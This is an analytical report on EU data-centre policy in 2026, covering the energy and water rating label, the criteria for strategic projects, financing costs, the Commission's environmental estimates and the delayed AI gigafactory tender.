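The Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 EU law, requires operators to report on every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The first deadline was 15 September 2024, and since 2025 it has been 15 May each year. In the first round, operators could leave out figures on energy, water, heat and renewables if they lacked the technical means to measure them.

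The Commission published an analysis of that reporting round in July 2025, according to its *Energy performance data centres*. Only about a third of the data centres above the threshold had reported, with an average PUE of a little under 1.4. Those that did not report are probably less efficient on the whole, since operators who do not measure energy use carefully are less likely to have reduced it. Even so, the impact assessment for the Act assumed an average of 1.29 for 2025.

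Outsiders can see very little of this information because the Commission and governments must keep each site's figures confidential and may publish only national and EU totals. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) identifies confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the most notable difficulties with the reporting duty. Operators have some reason to worry, because a competitor who knew a colocation site's energy use could work out how full it was. But a town has an equally good reason to ask how much water a nearby data centre uses, and water use reveals much less about customers.

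### The A-to-G label

The label would make part of the information public. The Commission adopted the rules for the label on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council have two months to object before the rules can take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), and either institution can extend that period by two months.

Each data centre above 500 kilowatts would get one grade for PUE and one for WUE, from A to G, like a refrigerator. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March, contains the PUE classes. The last column applies them to a site that does the same computing as the example:

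| Class | PUE | Yearly energy use at the class's upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | up to 1.15 | 705 GWh |
| B | up to 1.25 | 767 GWh |
| C | up to 1.35 | 828 GWh |
| D | up to 1.5 | 920 GWh |
| E | up to 1.7 | 1,042 GWh |
| F | up to 1.9 | 1,165 GWh |
| G | above 1.9 | no limit |

The example site would get a B for energy. For water, class A covers sites that use up to 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour and class G covers those that use more than 1.0, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which describes the revised July draft. With a WUE of 1.0, the site would only just avoid a G. The label would also show where the site's energy comes from, whether it has helped to pay for new energy capacity, how much flexibility it offers the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

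Small changes in definition can move a site from one class to another. The July draft requires operators to measure the energy of their computing equipment at the racks instead of further upstream. Electricity lost on the way to the racks would no longer count as computing energy, the denominator of PUE, so PUE values would rise, which is worse. Linklaters expects them to improve. If the loss is 2%, the example site's PUE would rise from 1.20 to 1.22, and a site at 1.24 would drop into class C. The July draft also lets operators deduct the energy they use to raise waste heat to a useful temperature. Without this deduction, the heat pump needed to heat 6,000 homes with the example site's 74 GWh would raise the site's PUE to 1.24.

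Technology companies object to several parts of the scheme. Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, sets out the position of CCIA Europe, their trade association:

- **Climate.** The same classes would apply in Finland and southern Spain, where cooling takes more energy. This is unfair if the label is meant to judge an operator's skill. However, the Commission wants it to help people compare data centres in the same region, and neighbours share a climate. For requirements in zones, governments could allow for the weather, because point (n) covers cooling degree days, a measure of how hot a place gets.
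- **Water.** Operators who want a better water grade may choose cooling that uses more electricity. The dry-cooling example shows that this concern is justified. The label would at least display both grades, so a buyer in a wet region could ignore the one for water.
- **Energy sources.** The label's measure of low-emission energy counts renewables and nuclear power but, according to CCIA Europe, not geothermal energy, clean hydrogen or electricity from batteries. Leaving out geothermal energy would be odd, since EU law treats it as renewable. The case for batteries is weaker, because a battery only returns electricity that some power plant has already produced.
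- **Investment.** CCIA Europe warns that the scheme could push data centres out of the EU. A grade alone is unlikely to matter much beside the gap in electricity prices with the United States. Binding limits might, if they forced operators to rebuild older sites.

The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, finds the label broadly acceptable in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) but criticises it for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. Suppose new servers cut the example site's computing energy by 20%, while the energy for cooling and other uses falls by only 10%. The site would use 601 GWh instead of 736 GWh, but its PUE would rise from 1.20 to about 1.22. A government that relied on PUE alone would conclude that the site had become slightly less efficient. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and could add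 indicators for the computing equipment then.

### Minimum standards are still to come

Operators could still run a class G data centre under the label and the reporting duty. On the day it proposed the Act, the Commission also said it would develop minimum standards for new and existing data centres, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). It had announced minimum standards for water a year earlier, in its Water Resilience Strategy, and Jones Day expected these to become part of the rating scheme, in *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026). The July draft of the scheme includes water grades but no minimum standard.

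A consultation on the standards runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study takes 24 months from early 2026, so it would finish well after the proposal is due. If the proposal took as long to pass as the first Chips Act or the AI Act, the standards would become law between the end of 2028 and mid-2030. Some data centres in the first zones could get their permits before then. Standards for existing sites would still apply to them later, but rebuilding a cooling system costs far more than designing a good one at the start.

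### Research on more efficient data centres

The Act would also support research through a programme called the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives. Under Article 4, its first operational objective is to make data centres more efficient and fit them better into the energy system. The European Commission would pursue the programme's objectives through large joint projects called grand challenges, which Annex I lists, and energy-efficient computing infrastructure is one of their themes. The technologies differ greatly in how close they are to ordinary use:

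| Technology | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid cooling | Carries heat away from dense AI chips | In common use for the newest chips |
| Waste-heat reuse | Warms homes and offices | In use where a heat network is close |
| Batteries | Cover short gaps and peaks in supply | Mature for hours, not for days |
| High-voltage direct current | Avoids losses when converting electricity | Close to wider use |
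| Clean hydrogen | Stores energy for longer periods | Pilot projects |
| Small modular reactors | Supply steady low-carbon power | None operating in the EU |

Direct current is promising because the grid supplies alternating current while chips run on direct current, and a data centre loses a little energy at each conversion. Avoiding some of these conversions would probably save a few percent, but the saving applies to every hour of operation. Making hydrogen from electricity and converting it back wastes around two-thirds of the energy, so hydrogen suits rare emergencies better than daily use.

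Small modular reactors are nuclear power stations of up to about 300 MW each that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. One reactor could supply two sites like the example. The first in the EU are unlikely to open before the early 2030s, so they will contribute little to the Commission's 2035 goal, and a data centre that needs power in 2030 would have to get it from another source. The Commission describes data centres in Article 4 as possible "anchor clients" for such technology, meaning early customers whose long contracts help to finance the first plants.

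The proposal reserves no fixed sum for this research. EU programmes such as Horizon Europe "may" fund it, and one Horizon topic for 2027, the European Commission's *Energy efficiency and sustainability of AI data processing in Data Centres (IA)*, already covers on-chip cooling and early-stage energy storage such as graphene-enhanced batteries. Better cooling can also save only a limited amount of energy in modern buildings. At the example site, everything except computing uses 123 GWh a year, so eliminating all of that use would save only 17% of the site's energy. Better chips and using servers more fully could save more. The European Commission cites a rough estimate that raising server use by 10% makes a data centre 5% more energy-efficient.

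### The Commission's own environmental estimates

The impact assessment compares a future without new policy with three options for increasing capacity. The figures include public-sector data centres, so capacity is somewhat higher than in the projections for commercial sites:

| Option | Capacity 2036 | PUE 2036 | Electricity 2036 | CO₂ equivalent, 2025 to 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new policy | 46.3 GW | 1.23 | 314 TWh | 495 million tonnes |
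| Guidelines and a forum | 52.2 GW | 1.18 | 339 TWh | 518 million tonnes |
| National fast-track areas | 65.9 GW | 1.12 | 408 TWh | 576 million tonnes |
| EU-level areas and funding | 58.7 GW | 1.05 | 340 TWh | 525 million tonnes |

The staff chose the national option and added the EU funding for research and deployment from the last option. They give no separate estimate for this combination. Its results would presumably fall between the two rows, with more capacity than the EU-level option and a better PUE than the national one.

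Every option leads to more emissions than no new policy. The staff still rated the environmental impact of the first and third options as positive, apparently because they gave more weight to emissions per gigawatt than to total emissions. They rated only the national option as negative. Their figures show that the national option would raise cumulative electricity demand by 18%. The text puts this increase at about 30%, which is the figure for 2036 alone.

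The staff's estimate for the national option assumes that PUE would fall to 1.12, partly because access to the fast-track areas would depend on a data centre's sustainability. The Act does not require this condition; Article 11(1) leaves it to each government. The staff warned that without it, the expansion could strain the grid and raise emissions. If PUE fell only to 1.23, as it would without new policy, the same capacity would use about 448 TWh in 2036, 40 TWh more than the staff expect.

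The staff assume that data centres used 99 TWh in 2025, which may also be too high. Agence Europe reports that the Commission's draft rules for the label cite 68 TWh for 2024, and consumption can hardly have grown by 46% in a year. If the 2025 figure is too high, the later ones probably are as well, though this would not change which option uses the most energy.

The staff's water figures are also inconsistent. They estimate that EU data centres consumed 76 billion litres in 2025, or about 1.0 litre per kilowatt-hour of computing, but elsewhere they give the current level as 1.8 litres. They expect that level to fall to 0.6 within ten years because of better cooling and voluntary industry targets. Even at 0.6 litres, the computing in the national option would use about 219 billion litres in 2036, nearly three times the 2025 estimate.

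The staff point out that data centres account for only 0.04% of the fresh water that the EU takes from rivers, lakes and the ground. This comparison understates their share, because power stations return most of the water they take, whereas water that evaporates in a cooling tower is lost to the local river. An EU average is also little help to a town with a falling water table, as the staff acknowledge by describing water systems as local.

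### Would efficient new sites limit the damage?

The European Commission argues that growth without sustainability requirements would be incompatible with the EU's climate goals, and that its measures would make each new gigawatt cleaner. Environmental groups respond that the effects on the climate and rivers depend on total emissions and water use, not on the amounts per gigawatt. The impact assessment supports their point about totals. The national option adds 42% more capacity than no new policy. To offset the energy used by that extra capacity, power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its IT equipment, would have to fall from 1.23 to 0.86, which is impossible because PUE cannot fall below 1.0.

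The EU's emissions limit is a better argument for the Commission than PUE. Power stations in the EU need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. Extra demand from data centres should therefore mostly raise the price of allowances and push other companies to cut their emissions, rather than raise total emissions. Commission staff left this effect out of their estimate of an additional 81 million tonnes. But politicians can loosen the limit if prices rise too far, and other industries and households would bear part of the cost.

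Some of the computing would take place even without new data centres in the EU. Customers may instead use a data centre in the United States, where the average kilowatt-hour causes more emissions, or keep old servers in an office basement with much worse cooling. Moving that work to an efficient site in Sweden would reduce global emissions. But the Commission also wants new data centres so that companies will use more AI, and that additional use would not replace existing computing. Commission staff do not estimate how much of the new capacity would.

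Neither argument helps much with water. No EU-wide market limits how much water data centres evaporate, and saving water in Virginia does not help a river in Spain. Governments could use the indicators in Article 11(1) to cap the total water that a zone's data centres take, because points (d) and (h) are totals for energy and water. With a cap of one billion litres a year, the zone would have room for one site like the example, or for 16 that each use a tenth as much water.

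## Selecting and financing strategic projects

Articles 10 to 13 cover every data centre in an acceleration zone. Under Article 14, the Commission could also designate individual data centres as strategic projects, inside or outside a zone. The Commission hopes the status will help them obtain public funding, but Article 14 provides no funding and lists no other advantage. Private companies would pay for nearly all the new capacity with or without the status.

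### How a project would become strategic

The Commission would select strategic projects through an open call for expressions of interest. Developers would submit evidence that their project meets at least two of five criteria and estimate how long it will operate. The single information point would help them work out whether their projects might qualify. The Commission would then decide whether to designate the project as strategic, and the designation would last for the project's predicted lifetime. This designation is separate from the status that Article 13 would automatically give every data centre in a zone for its environmental assessments.

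The Commission would have a lot of discretion. It "may" designate a project that meets the criteria, so it could also reject one. It would have no deadline for deciding and would not have to hold calls at regular intervals. Article 14 gives the host government no vote, although the project would use that country's land and electricity.

It is also unclear who would assess applications for strategic status. The European Commission wants 25 staff for the whole regulation, and the tasks it lists for them include advising governments on zones and managing a yearly study of capacity, but not assessing these applications. The workload may be light, since the impact assessment assumes only about 20 proposals every two years for EU research and deployment funding combined.

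The Commission could withdraw a designation if the project stopped meeting the criteria, or if incorrect information in the application had affected the result. Article 14 would not require the operator to report changes, so the Commission might not notice them. A data centre's building can last 20 or 30 years, but its servers usually last about five. An operator that qualified in 2030 partly by installing European processors could replace them with American ones in 2035.

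Projects would also stop meeting some criteria through no fault of the operator. A cooling system that is innovative in 2029 will be ordinary by 2039. Once a data centre has ended a local shortage, it no longer meets the criterion of relieving one, so the Commission could, on a literal reading, withdraw its status. The Commission is unlikely to do that, but a bank lending for 15 years would still prefer clearer wording. Parliament and the Council could have the Commission judge novelty and shortage once, when the operator applies, and later check only what the operator controls.

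### The five criteria

| A project must | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| Directly support essential public functions, such as healthcare, research or public safety | How much of its capacity must serve them |
| Include "highly sustainable or innovative features" | What counts as either, and whether one feature is enough |
| Help keep the electricity grid stable and meet the system's needs, as the grid operator evaluates them | When the grid operator must give its view, and by what standard |
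| Support the use of chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU | How many, and how important they must be |
| Relieve a major shortage of computing in an area identified under Article 15, and contribute significantly to the local economy | How big a shortage must be, and what a significant contribution is |

The grid criterion is the strictest, because someone other than the applicant must confirm that the project helps. The hardware criterion is probably the loosest. A server processor made in Ireland by the American company Intel would count, as would one designed by a French firm and made in Taiwan. The criterion also covers building-management equipment, so a European chip in the cooling controls might be enough. The applicant would also have to show that its purchase strengthens European supply chains, but any purchase from a European factory does that to some extent.

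The EU's rating scheme for data centres already provides a suitable measure of sustainability. The European Commission writes in its introduction to the proposal that it relies on this scheme to identify sustainable data centres, but Article 14 does not mention the scheme. If the article required an A for energy, officials could check the sustainability claim quickly, and the operator of the example site, which has a B, would know that the site had to improve.

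Three invented projects show how the criteria might work in practice:

- **The example site.** A European colocation company builds it near Frankfurt, reuses 10% of its energy as heat and rents space to banks and retailers.
- **A regional site.** A small Slovak cloud provider builds 5 MW in the east of the country for hospitals and a university. It uses ordinary cooling and servers from Asia.
- **A foreign-owned campus.** An American hyperscaler builds 400 MW in Spain, with liquid cooling, a large solar farm and batteries. Its customers include several ministries, and it buys servers from a Czech assembly plant.

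| Criterion | Example site | Regional site | Foreign-owned campus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public functions | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Sustainable or innovative | Arguable | No | Probably |
| Grid support | No | No | Yes, if the grid operator agrees |
| EU hardware | Only if it or its tenants buy some | No | Probably |
| Local shortage | Only if the Commission lists Frankfurt | Only if the Commission lists the area | Unlikely |

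The American campus could meet three criteria and perhaps four. It can afford batteries and a solar farm, and it buys enough servers to choose where they come from. Article 14 sets no ownership condition, so the Commission could not rule the campus ineligible because its owner is American. The regional site clearly meets one criterion, and would meet a second only if the Commission includes eastern Slovakia on a list it has not yet drawn up. The provider could add some European hardware to be safe, but the Commission would decide whether that is enough.

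The shortage criterion could also work against the Commission's aim of spreading data centres more evenly. A shortage could mean that customers cannot find space, as in Frankfurt, or that a region has few data centres, as in eastern Slovakia. Article 15 refers to "underserved areas", which suggests the second meaning, but Article 14's "major shortage of compute capacity" fits Frankfurt at least as well.

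### What designation would bring

Under Article 14, a project that lost its designation would lose "all rights connected to that status", but it is hard to say what these rights are. The faster permits in Article 13 depend on a project being in a zone, whether or not it is strategic. The possible benefits of strategic status are national support, money from EU programmes and a quality label called the competitiveness seal, but they appear only in recitals 42 and 43, which create no rights.

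**National support.** The act would allow but not require governments to support strategic projects within the EU's state-aid rules. These rules forbid governments from giving companies an advantage that distorts trade between member states, unless the Commission approves it or a general exemption covers it. Designating a project as strategic would not change the rules, but it might help a government argue that the project serves a wider European interest. The government would still have to show that the aid is necessary and no larger than needed.

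Governments can already subsidise investment in poorer regions, and several can jointly fund an "important project of common European interest". In 2023 the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion from seven countries for such a project on cloud computing. That money pays for research and the first industrial use of new technology, not for ordinary data centres. Governments can also offer tax relief, although a later government may end it. Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres in 2017 and abolished the reduction in 2023.

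National support also favours countries with money to spend. In 2022, Germany and France accounted for about three-quarters of the aid the Commission approved under state-aid rules loosened after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the same happened with data centres, public money would add capacity in two of the countries that already have the most.

**EU programmes.** According to recital 43, strategic projects "should be granted support" from EU funds, in line with each fund's objectives. The European Commission is more cautious in its impact assessment, calling the measure "only declarative" and using a fictitious sum to model its effects. The main source of funding would be the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission proposed in July 2025 for the 2028–2034 budget. Regional funds could help pay for data centres in poorer areas, and the InvestEU programme could guarantee part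 of a loan.

The proposed fund would award a **competitiveness seal** to high-quality projects that serve its objectives. A similar label, the Sovereignty Seal, has existed since 2024. It shows other public funders and private investors that EU evaluators have already judged a project good, which can spare the applicant another full assessment. The competitiveness seal would not come with money, and a strategic project would receive it only if the project also met the fund's conditions.

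All of this depends on negotiations over the EU's long-term budget, which needs the agreement of all 27 governments and the consent of Parliament. When the European Commission proposed the Act in June 2026, it called its amounts provisional and could not say how much each programme would contribute. The competitiveness fund could end up smaller or with different rules, and the seal could change with it, so developers planning projects now cannot count on either.

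### What tripling capacity would cost

Tripling the 2025 data-centre capacity of 12.4 GW means adding 24.8 GW. In western Europe, the building with its power and cooling equipment costs very roughly €10 million per MW. Servers are extra, and their price varies much more, but another €10 million per MW is a reasonable assumption for ordinary ones.

AI equipment costs several times as much. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, put the full cost of a 1 GW AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, or about €43 million to €52 million per MW at $1.15 to the euro. Huang sells the chips, so he knows the prices but benefits from high expectations. A campus of up to 1 GW that France and the United Arab Emirates announced that February had a budget of €30 billion to €50 billion, which comes to at least €30 million to €50 million per MW. The estimates below use €40 million:

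| What the added 24.8 GW contains | Cost per MW | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings, power and cooling, without servers | €10 million | €248 billion |
| Ordinary servers throughout | €20 million | €496 billion |
| Half ordinary servers, half AI equipment | €30 million | €744 billion |
| 15% ordinary servers, 85% AI equipment | €37 million | €918 billion |

The last row uses the AI-ready share of the capacity growth that the Commission's consultants expect by 2036. That share is probably too high for the first years, because a site can be ready for AI chips long before anyone installs them. But the table leaves out power lines and the replacement of worn-out servers, which would add a lot over a decade.

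The European Commission cites a claim that AI computing infrastructure can cost 10 to 30 times as much as a general-purpose data centre. If an ordinary site costs €20 million per MW, AI infrastructure would cost €200 million to €600 million per MW, far more than even Nvidia's chief executive suggests. The claim probably compares whole sites of different sizes.

These totals are the cost of tripling capacity, not the cost of the Act, because companies would spend most of the money without it, but about three years later.

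The public money is small by comparison. For 2028 to 2034, the European Commission asks for €34.6 million from the EU budget to run the Act, which would be enough to build a data centre of about 3.5 MW, without servers. Of the €34.6 million, about €25 million would pay for staff, and the rest for studies and similar tasks. Another €54.3 million would come from fees that public bodies pay for joint purchasing and for sharing servers.

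The competitiveness fund is much bigger, and the Commission proposed more than €50 billion over seven years for its digital technology part. But that money would also have to support chips, quantum computing, networks and AI research. Even if all of it went to data centres, it would cover only about a fifth of the cost of the buildings. The EU plans separate support for AI gigafactories, which are a small part of the total capacity.

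Private investors can provide money on the scale needed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together invested about €12 billion in European infrastructure in 2020, and Amazon has announced €7.8 billion for a European "sovereign" cloud alone. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, including the campus with the Emirates. Not all of the announced investment will happen, and some of it will pay for things other than data centres.

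The €744 billion estimate comes to €106 billion a year over seven years. The impact assessment puts the hyperscalers' worldwide capital spending in 2025 at $335 billion, or about €290 billion, so tripling the EU's capacity would take a little over a third of that amount every year. Some companies have this much to invest, but they could also invest it outside the EU, for example in Texas or the Gulf.

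### Why national governments would run the zones

The three options in the impact assessment differ mainly in who would be in charge. Under the EU-level option, the Commission would have chosen the fast-track areas itself, and an EU board would have had to approve each data centre's permits. The European Commission estimated these effects over ten years:

| Option | Time saved per data centre | Operators' benefits | Operators' costs | National authorities' costs |
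| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines and a forum | 10 days | €1 million to €3.5 million | €8 million to €18 million | €1 million to €2 million |
| National fast-track areas | 14 months | €8 billion to €27 billion | €7 million to €31 million | €106 million to €236 million |
| EU-level areas and funding | 3 months | €5 billion to €12 billion | €7 million to €27 million | €84 million to €90 million |

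Operators would lose money on the guidelines, since attending meetings and discussing drafts would cost them more than the ten days are worth. The EU-run scheme would be cheaper for authorities than the national one but would save much less time. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that its preferred package, the national option with EU funding added, offers the best balance of costs and benefits. It also concludes that the package respects subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves.

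The choice against an EU-run scheme is sensible even if one doubts the figures. A board in Brussels would know less about a plot's drainage or neighbours than a regional planning office, and projects would need its approval as well as going through local procedures. The staff also note that small companies might find an EU body distant and have trouble with the language. The one real advantage of an EU-run scheme is that a government that didn't want data centres could not quietly leave its zones unfinished.

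The benefits are much less certain than the table suggests. The staff took the time savings from the consultants' study and from talks with industry. They assume that a data centre now takes 32 months on average from planning to opening, and that a national facilitator would save six months and the fast-track areas another eight. That average is unlikely to include the long waits for power in the big hubs, where faster permits would not make data centres open sooner.

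Dividing the benefits by the months saved also gives surprisingly different values for each option, at €0.6 billion to €1.9 billion per month for the national option and €1.7 billion to €4 billion for the EU-run one. This may be partly because the staff count lower energy bills as a benefit and expect a better PUE under the EU-run option. If so, some of the benefit comes from more efficient cooling, not faster permits.

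All of these benefits go to operators. If roughly 870 data centres use the measures, as the consultants expect, each would gain between €9 million and €31 million on average. The total would far exceed the costs to companies and authorities, which together come to a few hundred million euros, but this comparison leaves out the cost of new power lines and the effects on neighbours.

### Do European builders need public money?

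Many companies would say that Europe's problem is getting permission to build, and that investment will follow once it is granted. In the European Commission's consultation, 29 of the 30 data-centre operators who answered supported faster approval for strategic or critical projects, while 19 supported public-private partnerships for large data centres. Dublin shows how delays can hold up projects that already have funding. According to the Commission, the freeze on grid connections there reportedly held up €8 billion to €10 billion of planned investment, and a subsidy would not have added any capacity until the grid operator could connect the sites.

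The Commission largely accepts this argument. Its staff rejected direct measures to increase private capital at an early stage, reasoning that faster permits would already make investment more attractive. They also expect help from the EU's wider effort to join up its capital markets.

But some companies have less access to capital than others. According to the Commission, Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. That is about 23 times the €361 million that OVHcloud, one of the largest European cloud providers, spent on all capital investment in its 2025 financial year. The Commission also finds that European investors have treated data centres as a niche, and that lenders see small providers outside the big hubs as particularly risky.

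A higher interest rate can matter a great deal to such a firm. Suppose a small provider builds a 10 MW data centre for €100 million, not counting servers, and borrows €70 million. If its bank charges 8% where a hyperscaler would pay 5%, the provider pays an extra €2.1 million in the first year, or about 15% of the site's annual electricity bill at the average EU price. An InvestEU guarantee, under which the EU budget absorbs part of the loss if the borrower fails, could persuade the bank to charge less. The guarantee would cost taxpayers little if most borrowers repaid, but taxpayers would bear part of the losses on projects that banks had been right to avoid.

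Companies' answers to the consultation are consistent with this. Tax incentives for sustainable technology were supported by 76% of small and medium-sized firms and 39% of large ones. Large firms were more likely to favour faster approval of strategic projects, at 81% compared with 70% of the smaller firms. Only 17 smaller firms answered, so a few different replies would have changed their percentages noticeably. Firms of any size are also likely to favour a tax cut they are offered.

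The case for relying on private capital is stronger when the goal is to increase total data-centre capacity, because demand already attracts investors and no foreseeable public budget could pay for more than a small share of the cost. A 20% subsidy for the buildings alone would cost about €50 billion, and much of it would go to companies that would have built anyway. Public money makes more sense where the Commission wants something the market does not supply, such as a data centre in a region that investors ignore or a first full-scale test of a new cooling system.

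Article 14 does not make that distinction well. In recital 42, the Commission writes that strategic projects should address a market failure without crowding out private financing. That is a better test than most of the five criteria, but the article does not include it. If Parliament and the Council added it, the company behind the American campus would have to explain why it needed help to build in Spain despite being one of the world's richest, while the Slovak provider could present its rejected loan applications as evidence of need.

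Public bodies can also help a data centre get built by becoming its customers. The European Commission attributes part of the American providers' early growth to large government contracts, including one worth $600 million that the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon in 2013. A ten-year contract with the hospitals might help the Slovak provider more than designation because, unlike a designation or a seal, it would provide a steady income that a bank could lend against.

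## Public AI computing and shared public servers

The EU is already trying to get AI computing built by promising to buy it. EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and participating countries buy and run shared supercomputers, wants to buy computing time at up to seven AI gigafactories. Private consortia would build these very large sites for training and running advanced AI models. By early December 2026, EuroHPC had not yet chosen any.

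The Act would not change that plan. Articles 7 to 9 cover how governments plan public AI computing and who gets time on it, and Articles 34 to 36 would let public bodies lend each other idle servers.

### What EuroHPC runs today

EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Two of them, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, are exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on the machines through regular calls.

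EuroHPC allocates this time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, so in a year (8,760 hours) without downtime it could supply about 210 million GPU-hours. The EU paid half of JUPITER's cost and gets a corresponding share of its time, and Germany controls the rest.

EuroHPC is also setting up 19 AI factories, which combine an AI supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. Thirteen "antennas" give companies in places without an AI factory a local office and remote access to an AI supercomputer. Start-ups and small firms get this help free. In April, EuroHPC JU (2026) invited proposals for coordinating the factories and antennas better, so that their computers, data and services work as one system.

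The usual grants are small by the standards of AI developers. One of EuroHPC's tracks for companies offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for three weeks. A start-up could use that to adapt an existing model to Czech medical records, but not to train a large model from scratch.

### The gigafactory tender

The gigafactories are meant for large AI models. EuroHPC's original mandate did not allow it to buy computing time from them, so the Council extended the mandate in Regulation (EU) 2026/150. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires a site to have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factories. If JUPITER is used for comparison, that means 72,000 to 96,000 chips.

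The EU and national governments plan to spend up to €10 billion on AI gigafactories and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The EU would contribute up to €500 million or €1 billion per site, depending on the option, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) ("Brussels extends the call for the EU's AI gigafactories"). Even if all seven sites got €1 billion, national governments would have to add €3 billion to reach the full €10 billion.

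An AI data centre costs roughly €40 million per MW, so €30 billion would pay for about 750 MW. Divided among seven gigafactories, that is about 107 MW each, only slightly more than the example site. Together, the seven would provide about 3% of the capacity the EU must add to triple its 2025 total.

The plan has slipped repeatedly:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | The Commission announces €20 billion for up to five gigafactories |
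| 2025 | An informal call attracts 77 proposals |
| February 2026 | Earliest planned date for the official tender |
| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC opens the tender, with bids due on 12 November |
| October 2026 | EuroHPC moves the deadline to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | EuroHPC moves the deadline for Lot 1, one of the tender's two parts, to 4 February 2027 |
| Late November 2026 | EuroHPC moves the deadline for Lot 2 to 30 December |
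| Early 2027 | Planned choice of winners |
| Second half of 2028 | The first sites open, if they meet the 18-month target |

The original €20 billion came from the InvestAI programme, and the European Investment Bank later agreed to help consortia turn their proposals into projects that banks would finance, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the 77 proposals included potential sites in ten countries, from Portugal to Finland. These proposals were informal and not binding, so their number is better evidence of interest than of readiness to invest.

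EuroHPC first postponed the deadline after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) ("Europe extends the deadline for the AI gigafactories"). The lack of bids was probably less serious than it looks, because three weeks remained and bidders for a contract of this size usually submit in the last few days. EuroHPC later extended the deadline for Lot 1 because some governments had not finished the budget procedures they needed to commit their money, and for Lot 2 because bidders wanted more time.

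Lot 2 has at least one serious bidder, a consortium formed by the Spanish and Catalan governments with Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Eighteen member states, including Spain, would buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC.

### Objections to the gigafactory plan

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion is committed. EuroHPC confirms that most of the public money is to come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which is still under negotiation. In the plan's defence, the public side is buying computing time and does not have to pay for most of it until the sites open, in 2028 at the earliest. But a consortium has to order chips and borrow money in 2027, and banks will be wary of lending when the public customer's budget has not been agreed.

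According to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders' questions, a country's funding commitment lapses if EuroHPC chooses no site there, although its government may still support a site elsewhere. Governments would therefore pay mostly for gigafactories at home. EuroHPC also expects the sites to be in at least seven member states, so if it chooses seven single-country projects, no country can have two. Spreading the sites keeps many governments interested, but it may mean rejecting a second good site in Finland for a weaker one where electricity costs twice as much.

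Another objection is that the chips would be American. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports the gigafactories but pressed for European control in a March letter to EuroHPC, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia. Consortia may buy from any supplier in Europe or "likeminded countries" and may set aside part of their purchases for European start-ups, according to the Commission's announcement, which CDE Almería republished.

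The Commission has little choice for now, since no European company sells a comparable chip in large numbers. Installed chips would keep working if relations with the US worsened, so the immediate risk is small. The greater risk comes about five years later, when the site needs new chips. In January 2025 the US government announced export rules that would have limited AI chip sales to several EU countries, including Poland, but it withdrew them that May. A European-owned gigafactory would have had no more protection from those rules than an American-owned one.

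Critics also complain about the pace. Sedlák argues in *Sliby vs. realita* ("Promises versus reality") that bureaucracy is still holding up the planned Czech gigafactory. If the first sites open in the second half of 2028, more than three years will have passed since the announcement. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed its first 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in about four months. It used an empty factory and relied on gas turbines that angered the neighbours, so European governments may not want to copy it. Public buyers also have to run an open competition, though the bidding period alone has now lasted longer than xAI's installation.

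The plan is also small compared with what private companies are doing. Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have between 500,000 and 670,000 chips in total. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal to use up to one million of Google's AI chips, although these are not directly comparable with Nvidia's. The €30 billion is about a tenth of what the hyperscalers invested worldwide in 2025.

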